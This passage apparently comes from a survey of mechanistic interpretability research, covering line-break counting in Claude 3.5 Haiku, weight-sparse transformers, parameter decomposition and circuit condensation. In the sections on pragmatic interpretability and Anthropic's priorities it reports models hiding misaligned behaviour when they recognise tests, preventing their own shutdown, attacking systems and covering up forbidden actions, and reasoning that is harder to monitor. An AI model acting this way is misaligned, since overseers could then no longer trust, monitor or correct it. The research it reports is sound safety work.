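On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges. The ordinary search needed 30%, so the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges. On a shifted set of prompts, the certified circuit was 40% smaller than the ordinary one and slightly more accurate. On the task with ranges of years, it was up to 80% smaller. Certification took about 2.4 times as long as a single search. It left the model unchanged, unlike methods that shrink a circuit by training the model further.

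The guarantee covers the stability of the selection, not its correctness. If a search method makes the same mistake on every subset of the prompts, certification will preserve the mistake. A certified circuit also need not be unique or especially small. Chen and colleagues found two circuits that each used less than a third as many edges as the certified one, although their tests differed.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead guarantee a circuit's behaviour. They use neural-network verifiers, programs that prove statements about a network's outputs, to find circuits that agree with the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs. They can also prove agreement for a continuous range of patched activations. This is closer to what someone worried about untested inputs needs, but Anani and colleagues point out that exact verifiers restrict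 the method to small models, such as classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs.

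## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

The circuit for indirect objects comes from an early language model, and its heads pass on discrete things such as a name or a position in the sentence. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a quantity.

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a new line starts when the next word won't fit. A person can see how much space is left, but a language model receives only token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the word it would write next.

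In the study's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, so the model writes it on the same line.

### Why this task made a good sub-system

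The main advantage of studying line breaking is that researchers can generate as much test text as they like and know the right answer at every token. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at a chosen width between 15 and 150 characters, so they knew the exact value of each quantity the model would need.

By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the mechanism is unusually clean because line breaking is common in training text and models do it well. They recommend choosing tasks that come naturally to models over tasks that interest researchers. This makes success more likely, but the result may not apply to behaviours that a model performs unreliably.

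The researchers first tried patching and probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from activations. They made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they didn't expect the model to represent the line width only at the tokens that end lines. They then used 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, to draw an attribution graph. An attribution graph traces how the features active on one prompt excite or inhibit each other. This one contained features for the current count, the line width, the characters remaining and the planned next word.

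### The count as a position on a curve

Ten features in the early layers track the number of characters since the last line break, and each is active over a range of counts. At the word "called" in the example, the feature covering roughly 35–55 characters and the one covering 45–65 were both active. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire at particular locations.

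Because neighbouring ranges overlap, the features looked like samples from something continuous. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay in order along a twisting curve. The researchers call the curve a manifold, a shape that looks flat or straight from close up. The model represents its estimate of the count as a position on this curve.

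Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve from the lengths of individual tokens. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends to the last line break and adds vectors that represent 5–20 characters. About eight tokens into the line, it no longer attends to the break and adds a vector for about 40 characters, since tokens average about five characters with their spaces. It then adjusts this estimate down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

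Other heads do the same at different distances from the break. The output of each first-layer head varies almost along a straight line, and the outputs form a curve only when added together. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Probes after the second layer still have a typical error of about five characters, and the next layers make the estimate more precise.

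### Why a curve is efficient

A curve through six dimensions keeps the vectors for different counts at similar lengths and still separates them. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to differ by a fixed amount to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Layer normalisation would then rescale the long vectors and shrink the differences between them. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but use up 150 dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985.

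Fitting the curve into so few dimensions causes what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart are slightly similar again. Ringing is the form that interference between features in superposition takes when the features lie along a curve.

To see whether packing alone could cause this, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing.

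Gurnee and colleagues describe such curves as optimal, but that is relative to simplified models like this one. To compare two counts, the real model has to slide the whole curve along itself with a linear map. The simulation leaves out this requirement, and most of its curves don't allow such a map, though curves built from sine and cosine waves do. These waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in the real curve than the best possible set of the same number of dimensions.

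### Comparing two positions by rotation

At each line break, the model represents the width of the line just ended as a position on a second curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two curves. Their queries come from the current count and their keys from the line width, and the dot product of query and key is the attention score.

A single circle is enough to show the principle. Suppose each character takes up 2°, so a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when the count equals the width. By then the line is already full. If the head first rotates the count forward by 16°, which is eight characters, the score is highest when eight characters remain:

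| Characters so far | 20 | 34 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Characters remaining** | 30 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| **Score without rotation** | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| **Score with rotation** | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The same rotation works at any width, so the score is highest at a count of 72 when lines are 80 characters wide. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the dot product could only multiply them. A count of 42 would then score 2,100 with a width of 50 and 3,360 with a width of 80, although the second line has far more space left.

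The peak on one circle is broad, but adding a second circle, on which each character takes up 12°, sharpens it, much as extra frequencies do in modular addition. If the head rotates both circles by eight characters and averages the scores, the score at 42 characters stays at 1.00, while the score at 46 drops to 0.83. The average falls to −0.07 at 27 characters but rises again to 0.75 at 12, an effect called ringing. Softmax reduces the influence of these weaker peaks because it gives the most weight to the highest scores.

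The rotation is just as clear in the real model. Before a boundary head acts, the vectors for count and width are most alike when the two numbers are equal, and even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly above the count, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

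A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space. In the circle example, a head tuned to 8 characters gives the same score when 4 or 12 remain. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one boundary head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads, each with a different rotation, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values.

### The final decision

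Near the end of the network, the model has to compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents the two numbers in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, which makes the comparison easy. In a simplified version, one coordinate holds the space left and the other the length needed, so "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" at (8, 4). A straight line through the points with equal coordinates separates words that fit from words that don't.

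Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen place where the line should break scored higher than a randomly chosen place where it shouldn't. Some of the errors arise because the model can't always predict the next word.

The attribution graph for "aluminum" shows the same comparison in terms of features. Its most influential feature is active when the next word would overrun the line, and it makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. The two largest inputs to this feature are a feature for planning to write "aluminum" and one that the boundary heads activate. Other features suppress a line break when the next word will only just fit.

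### Interventions and an illusion

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the dimensions that hold the count in one early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Removing dimensions can damage unrelated features that share them, but this is less likely here because the count is active at almost every token.

In a more precise test, the researchers changed the model's internal character count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. In three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters from the last two tokens and added the average for a different number. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Later in the network, they could also control the decision by changing the two dimensions that represent the number of characters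 remaining.

The researchers also used their understanding of the counting heads to make the model miss a line break. On a broader range of text, they found that some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one instead attended to the string "@@". This string marks positions in git diffs, which list changes to code and in which it can make sense to count from somewhere other than the line break. The researchers predicted that "@@" would disrupt counting in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break. They compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

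To check whether any odd string would have the same effect, they inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same positions. The original probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately but left a line break as the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. This is good evidence that the heads matter, because it comes from text outside the original task. Predicting how many characters the model miscounts by would be an even stronger test.

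### What the account leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues explain how the model measures a line but not how it chooses a maximum width when earlier lines have different lengths. It might use the longest line so far or an average that favours recent lines. They didn't study how the model handles uncertainty in its own count, documents whose width changes, or special cases such as links and footnotes. They also ignored the MLPs in the counting stage, which affected the count about a quarter as much as the attention heads did.

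The description of the final comparison is also incomplete because it covers only the case of one likely next word made of one token. Several words of different lengths are often plausible. An ideal predictor would take the probability of every word that is too long to fit and give it to the line break. The model didn't seem to do this when Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions with and without line breaks in the prompt. They also don't know how it handles words of several tokens.

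The interventions tested each stage separately. Nobody has run the whole mechanism with everything outside it ablated, so it has no faithfulness score to compare with the indirect-object circuit's.

### Features or a curve?

The ten features and the curve describe the same thing. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the result followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the curve into similar ranges, so the division isn't arbitrary, though some features split further according to the line width.

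The comparison is easier to explain with the curve than with features. An analyst using features has to list how each count feature interacts with each width feature through each boundary head. A single rotation of the curve per head summarises all of these interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax".

But they found the curve only because they had already learned from the features which quantities to look for. To plot a curve, researchers must also know the variable and be able to measure it, which is easy for a character count but much harder for a concept such as politeness. They relied on features alone for the part of the computation that chooses the word "aluminum".

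Features can be hard to recognise too. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and could tell them apart only after testing them on their artificial text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same set-up to openly available models. Its sparse autoencoders again had features that each peak at certain positions, but automatically generated labels often didn't describe these features' role in counting. Model size alone didn't determine how well a model predicted line breaks.

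### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Anyone can check whether a model breaks lines correctly by reading its output, so the study is useful mostly for what it shows about methods and about networks in general. It needed a very large dictionary of features and a great deal of researchers' time, and people disagree about whether such lessons justify the effort.

Six weeks after the study appeared, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Neel Nanda had earlier led the work on modular addition. The team wants its research to help artificial general intelligence turn out well, and it was disappointed by how little progress ambitious interpretability work had made, including its own. Superposition, self-repair and the persistent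 errors of sparse autoencoders had hindered that work. Models had also begun to use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which made their behaviour harder to trace.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend starting from a goal that matters for safety and choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. They then advise trying the simplest methods first. Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

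The team learned a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but it couldn't tell how a given error affected their usefulness. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

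Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't think reverse-engineering should stop, but they call it "one bet among several" and want people to judge it by its results on tasks. They hold projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because such models may have quirks that don't generalise. The line-breaking study does better by these standards, since it examined a commercial model. Its illusion is also the kind of handcrafted adversarial example that they accept as a test of understanding, though they would still ask which safety problem the study helps to solve.

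### The case for full reverse-engineering

Gurnee and colleagues want more deep case studies. They argue that studying a specific behaviour provides fast feedback, exposes weaknesses in existing methods and gives researchers better concepts for the next case. In their own study, the first probes failed, which showed that patching and probing could miss a mechanism that features revealed.

Others hope to understand whole networks. Cammarata thinks this is now much more realistic because researchers can study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running many experiments, and reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. If Cammarata is right, explaining one behaviour should take less work. ARC wants complete explanations because a model's worst behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test.

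Another objection is that useful discoveries are hard to plan. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers for such predictions steers them away from important science. Others replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which can greatly reduce the risks from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.

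*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint about measurement. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than methods that don't, but a pragmatic researcher compares both on the same task. Researchers then continue with the methods that perform best on the task, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had already argued that a task can measure understanding itself. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

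### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly worked on the long-term goal of understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

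Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the needs of current safety work. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models' written reasoning may become less informative as they do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

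This weakens one part of the DeepMind team's advice. Nanda, Engels and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to find out why it sometimes prevented its own shutdown. They found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and that it always complied once the prompt made this clear. If written reasoning becomes less reliable, researchers will need to look inside models more often. They may still not need a complete explanation, because a monitor only has to detect the relevant state.

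Some recent work doesn't fit neatly on either side. Shone and Dunlap used their descriptions of individual neurons to help an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models through further training. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped to show how. These are the kind of practical results the DeepMind team asks for, but they relied on the ambitious side's claim that a network's own parts are understandable.

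## Networks trained or decomposed so that parts separate

Researchers who can't find separable parts in a network can try to make them. They can train a network with very few connections, rewrite an existing network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, or train an existing network further until one behaviour relies on fewer connections. But training changes the network, so an explanation of the trained network may not apply to the one researchers wanted to understand.

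### Weight-sparse transformers

An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero, so each neuron reads from nearly every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels, and an analyst has far fewer connections to follow.

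The networks resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and, over the first half of training, usually reduced the share of weights they kept. The optimiser still calculated an update for every weight, so a weight at zero could become nonzero again if its update was large enough. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

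They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the network has to continue with `.add` if a variable was defined earlier as a set, or `+=` if it was defined as a string. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

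To prune the network down to a circuit, Gao and colleagues gave every node an on/off switch. A node that is off outputs its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense networks that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task. Making a network wider without changing the number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

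### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. In the task, the opening token is `("` or `('`, and the network has to choose between `")` and `')`. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. At the opening token, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
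2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a roughly constant positive number. The head therefore attends to the position with the highest key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

Suppose the key is 3 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens, and the query is 2. The attention scores are then 6 and 0, and softmax gives the opening mark about 98% of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.98 or −0.98.

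Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all kinds of code. This raised the loss by about 18% of the increase caused by removing the head's output, so treating the query as constant is a good but not exact simplification. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't.

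A second circuit, which determines whether the network closes one list or two, led to a prediction about new inputs. The circuit averages the output of an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If the detector outputs 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, one bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10. But two brackets in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability.

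The researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### The cost, and bridges to dense networks

Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors have hardware that quickly multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but networks with scattered nonzero weights can't use it. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but never close it. They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the extra computation as a "terrible cost" of ensuring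 sparse interactions. Gao also considers having to train a new network a downside that researchers accept to get clean circuits.

Since nobody will train a frontier model this way, Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse networks to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse network alongside a dense one and linked the two before each attention and MLP layer with a pair of maps called a bridge. One map converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and the other converts them back. Training also rewarded correct predictions when a calculation began in one network and finished in the other.

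They tested the bridges on two four-layer sparse networks, each connected to the same dense network. On a string with double quotes, they moved the sparse network's quote-type channel towards the value it takes for single quotes, used the bridge to convert this change, and applied it to the dense network. The dense network's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense network expect a colon after `return True` as it would after `while True`, had a weaker effect.

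These edits show that the dense network represents the type of quotation mark in a direction that the bridge can find. Researchers might have found such a direction without the bridge, by comparing average activations for the two kinds of string. The edits don't show that the dense network has the interesting part of the circuit, a separate detector that finds the opening mark.

### Pruning can invent a circuit

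The circuits may not even describe the sparse network correctly. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse networks on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse networks have smaller circuits. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to follow a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. There was no reason for the network to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the outputs, needed about 10 nodes.

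Choosing which of thousands of nodes to keep is a form of training, so pruning can assemble a calculation that the intact network never performs. In one of Drori's circuits for the sensible task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, although it attended strongly to the name in the full network. Pruning also changed the meaning of other nodes.

Drori also tested circuits on prompts unlike those used for pruning. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", referring to Leo. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by using the first name's gender or by reversing the second's. The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Pruning often found a circuit that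 used only the second name.

Layer normalisation makes this problem worse. As in self-repair, it scales up whatever remains after an ablation, so a weak signal for the right answer can look strong. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full network's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Drori replaced missing nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which might have given more faithful circuits. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits would fail a stricter test, which can replace an irrelevant node's output with any value that node takes on ordinary text.

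A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had run into the same problem. In a large network, a search can get almost any result by ablating important components whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter recommends choosing adversarially which of the discarded components to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it still works under the most damaging choice.

### Decomposing the weights

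Parameter decomposition looks for a better way to divide up a trained network's weights without changing the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It builds on attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which researchers had applied to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small.

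VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how much of the direction V_c is present in the incoming activations and writes that amount along the direction U_c. The last term, Δ, is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

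For example, let V = (1, 1) and U = (2, 0). For activations of (3, 1), the dot product with V is 3 + 1 = 4, so the subcomponent outputs 4 × (2, 0) = (8, 0). For (1, −1), the dot product is 0, so the subcomponent outputs (0, 0) and ablating it would have no effect on that input.

A separate network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, g, at every token. A value of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means the model should work without it. To test these estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0 can therefore be set anywhere from fully off to fully on, while one with g = 1 stays on. VPD always treats the remainder Δ as unimportant.

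VPD requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed. Removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel. If one subcomponent raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, even though removing either one alone changes the output. VPD can't try every combination, so it tries some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

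Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

- L_adversarial and L_random measure how far the model's predictions move under the two kinds of ablation.
- L_importance adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive constant, so that few are important on any input.
- L_frequency multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + s), where s is the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch. This discourages one subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs.
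- L_remainder is the squared size of Δ.

### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding matrices. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. Most responded to a recognisable kind of text. When the researchers increased the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a larger and sparser one, instead used nearly all the extra capacity and split their features into narrower ones. The stable count is some evidence that VPD finds divisions that exist in the network.

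In one attention layer, several heads attended to recent tokens, and ablating a single query subcomponent greatly reduced this behaviour in all of them. The head that showed it most strongly put only about 60% of its attention on the previous token and also served other functions. A circuit that used whole heads as its units would split this shared mechanism across several heads and mix it with unrelated ones.

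In the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when all the others are completely ablated. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb. But when an adversary chose how much of the discarded subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that used adversarial ablation kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443.

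Bushnaq and colleagues think that much of the circuit-finding literature has this problem. The three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found for indirect objects is an obvious candidate. But an adversary can also break a correct explanation by combining many small, meaningless effects. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same ablations across a whole batch of text. They haven't determined how robust a good explanation should be.

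Their own decomposition fails against a strong adversary. The damage, measured by KL divergence (zero when two sets of predictions are identical), was 0.83 after 20 of the adversary's optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gave about 67. Even without an adversary, keeping only the subcomponents marked as important reduced the model's performance to its level 12% of the way through training. Random ablations reduced it to its level 27% of the way through.

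Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model. They chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary further training on 947 examples had the same effect and did less damage to other predictions. They say they picked this example because it looked easy. They also note that their graphs show which subcomponents influence which others, but not the calculation in enough detail to reproduce the model's output.

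### Circuit condensation

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model and a chosen behaviour, and trains the model to carry out that behaviour through fewer connections. The graph's nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%, replacing their signals with those from a prompt that has a different answer.
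3. Train an adapter, a small set of added weights, so that the model's predictions through the remaining edges match the original model's. The original weights stay fixed.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy stays within five percentage points and the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rises by no more than 5% on a mixed set of other prompts. Otherwise, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

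The adapter learns from the original model's full predictions because training on the right answers could teach it a new way to do the task. Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in each of eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the best circuit of comparable accuracy that a leading search method found in the unmodified model.

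| Behaviour | Average reduction in edges | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **Indirect objects** | 17.7 times | 209 times |
| **Repeating a sequence** | 18.2 times | 316 times |
| **Subject-verb agreement** | 5.1 times | 31 times |
| **Completing documentation for code** | 2.7 times | 36 times |

The overall average reduction was 8.1 times. In the two exceptions, condensation increased the circuit size from 798 to 1,877 edges and from 240 to 453. Without the adapter, the same procedure gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

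Small circuits allow exhaustive tests that are impossible on large ones. A computer can try all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 edges, but not all 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of one with 400. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 condensed circuits with at most 13 edges, and 11 had no smaller subset that still did the task. Seven others had one to three unnecessary edges, and the last one had 12 edges when three were enough. The corresponding circuits in the unmodified models had a median of 416 edges.

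### Is it still the same network?

Wang and colleagues had already described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, so condensation can be checked against a known mechanism. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that they named. The ordinary search needed 61 heads, including 25 of those 26. Condensation kept all three main name movers but dropped three of the eight backup name movers, so it found a sufficient part of the mechanism but lost some of the redundancy that makes the original hard to analyse.

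Senthil Kumar offers further evidence that condensed circuits describe the original models. Typically, all of a condensed circuit's edges were in the larger circuit that the ordinary search found. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. In 10 of the 11 settings where the comparison was possible, all of them on agreement or repetition, they also predicted the original model's mistakes better than ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. Predicting mistakes is the strongest of these tests, since two networks can easily agree on right answers for different reasons.

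In one experiment, however, the condensed circuit fit the published explanation better than GPT-2 did. Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that, according to Wang and colleagues, determines which name the name movers avoid. This changed the answer as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in an ordinary circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. Someone who studied only the condensed circuit would therefore overestimate how well the explanation accounts for GPT-2. Condensation also ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so its circuits might fail an adversarial test as badly as the six subcomponents did.

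The objection is harder to answer for weight-sparse networks, because they are different networks from the dense ones people use. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense networks learn the same basic circuits, and suggest building a series of sparse networks, up to the ability of GPT-3, to learn what to look for in larger models. Induction heads are an encouraging precedent, since researchers found them in small attention-only models before finding them in large ones. But Zhong and colleagues reported that holding a network's attention weights fixed was enough to change how it did modular addition, and forcing 99.9% of the weights to zero is a more drastic constraint.

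Gao and colleagues have limited direct evidence that dense networks work like their sparse ones. Sparse and dense networks predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense networks with different random starting weights do. This could mean that some tokens are hard for any network. The mistake with long lists is better evidence, because they used the sparse circuit to predict a surprising failure that dense networks shared. However, other ways of counting brackets might also fail on long lists.

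A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. This supports the claim that sparse networks are easier to understand, but it also confirms that they differ from dense ones in how well their parts can be understood separately.

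Parameter decomposition largely avoids the objection. The subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights, and every combination of them is a network with the same architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues contrast this with transcoders, which can learn calculations that the original network couldn't perform. However, many different sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, and the training objective determines which set VPD finds. A decomposition can therefore add up exactly and still divide the network in the wrong places, which is why its failure against a strong adversary matters.

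The same adversarial test would help judge weight-sparse networks. Gao and colleagues have released their models and pruned circuits, so other researchers could restore adversarially chosen nodes outside the quotation-mark circuit and check whether the network still closes the string correctly.

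## Methods from physics

A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without knowing the path of any molecule. Some researchers hope to explain neural networks in a similar way, by finding quantities and laws that hold across many networks rather than tracing circuits in a single one.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is already emerging. (The first author is Jamie Simon, not the economist Herbert Simon.) They call it learning mechanics because it studies how parameters move during training, much as mechanics studies how forces move objects. Researchers know the rule that updates a network exactly and can record every weight, which physicists can rarely do with a natural system. The difficulty is that so many parts interact. The evidence falls into five groups:

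| Approach | Example from physics | Example from neural networks | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solvable cases** | The hydrogen atom | Networks without non-linear functions | A general solvable model of deep, non-linear networks |
| **Limits** | A gas with infinitely many particles | Infinitely wide networks | Proof that real networks approximate the limit |
| **Empirical laws** | Kepler's laws | Loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute | A way to predict the powers in advance |
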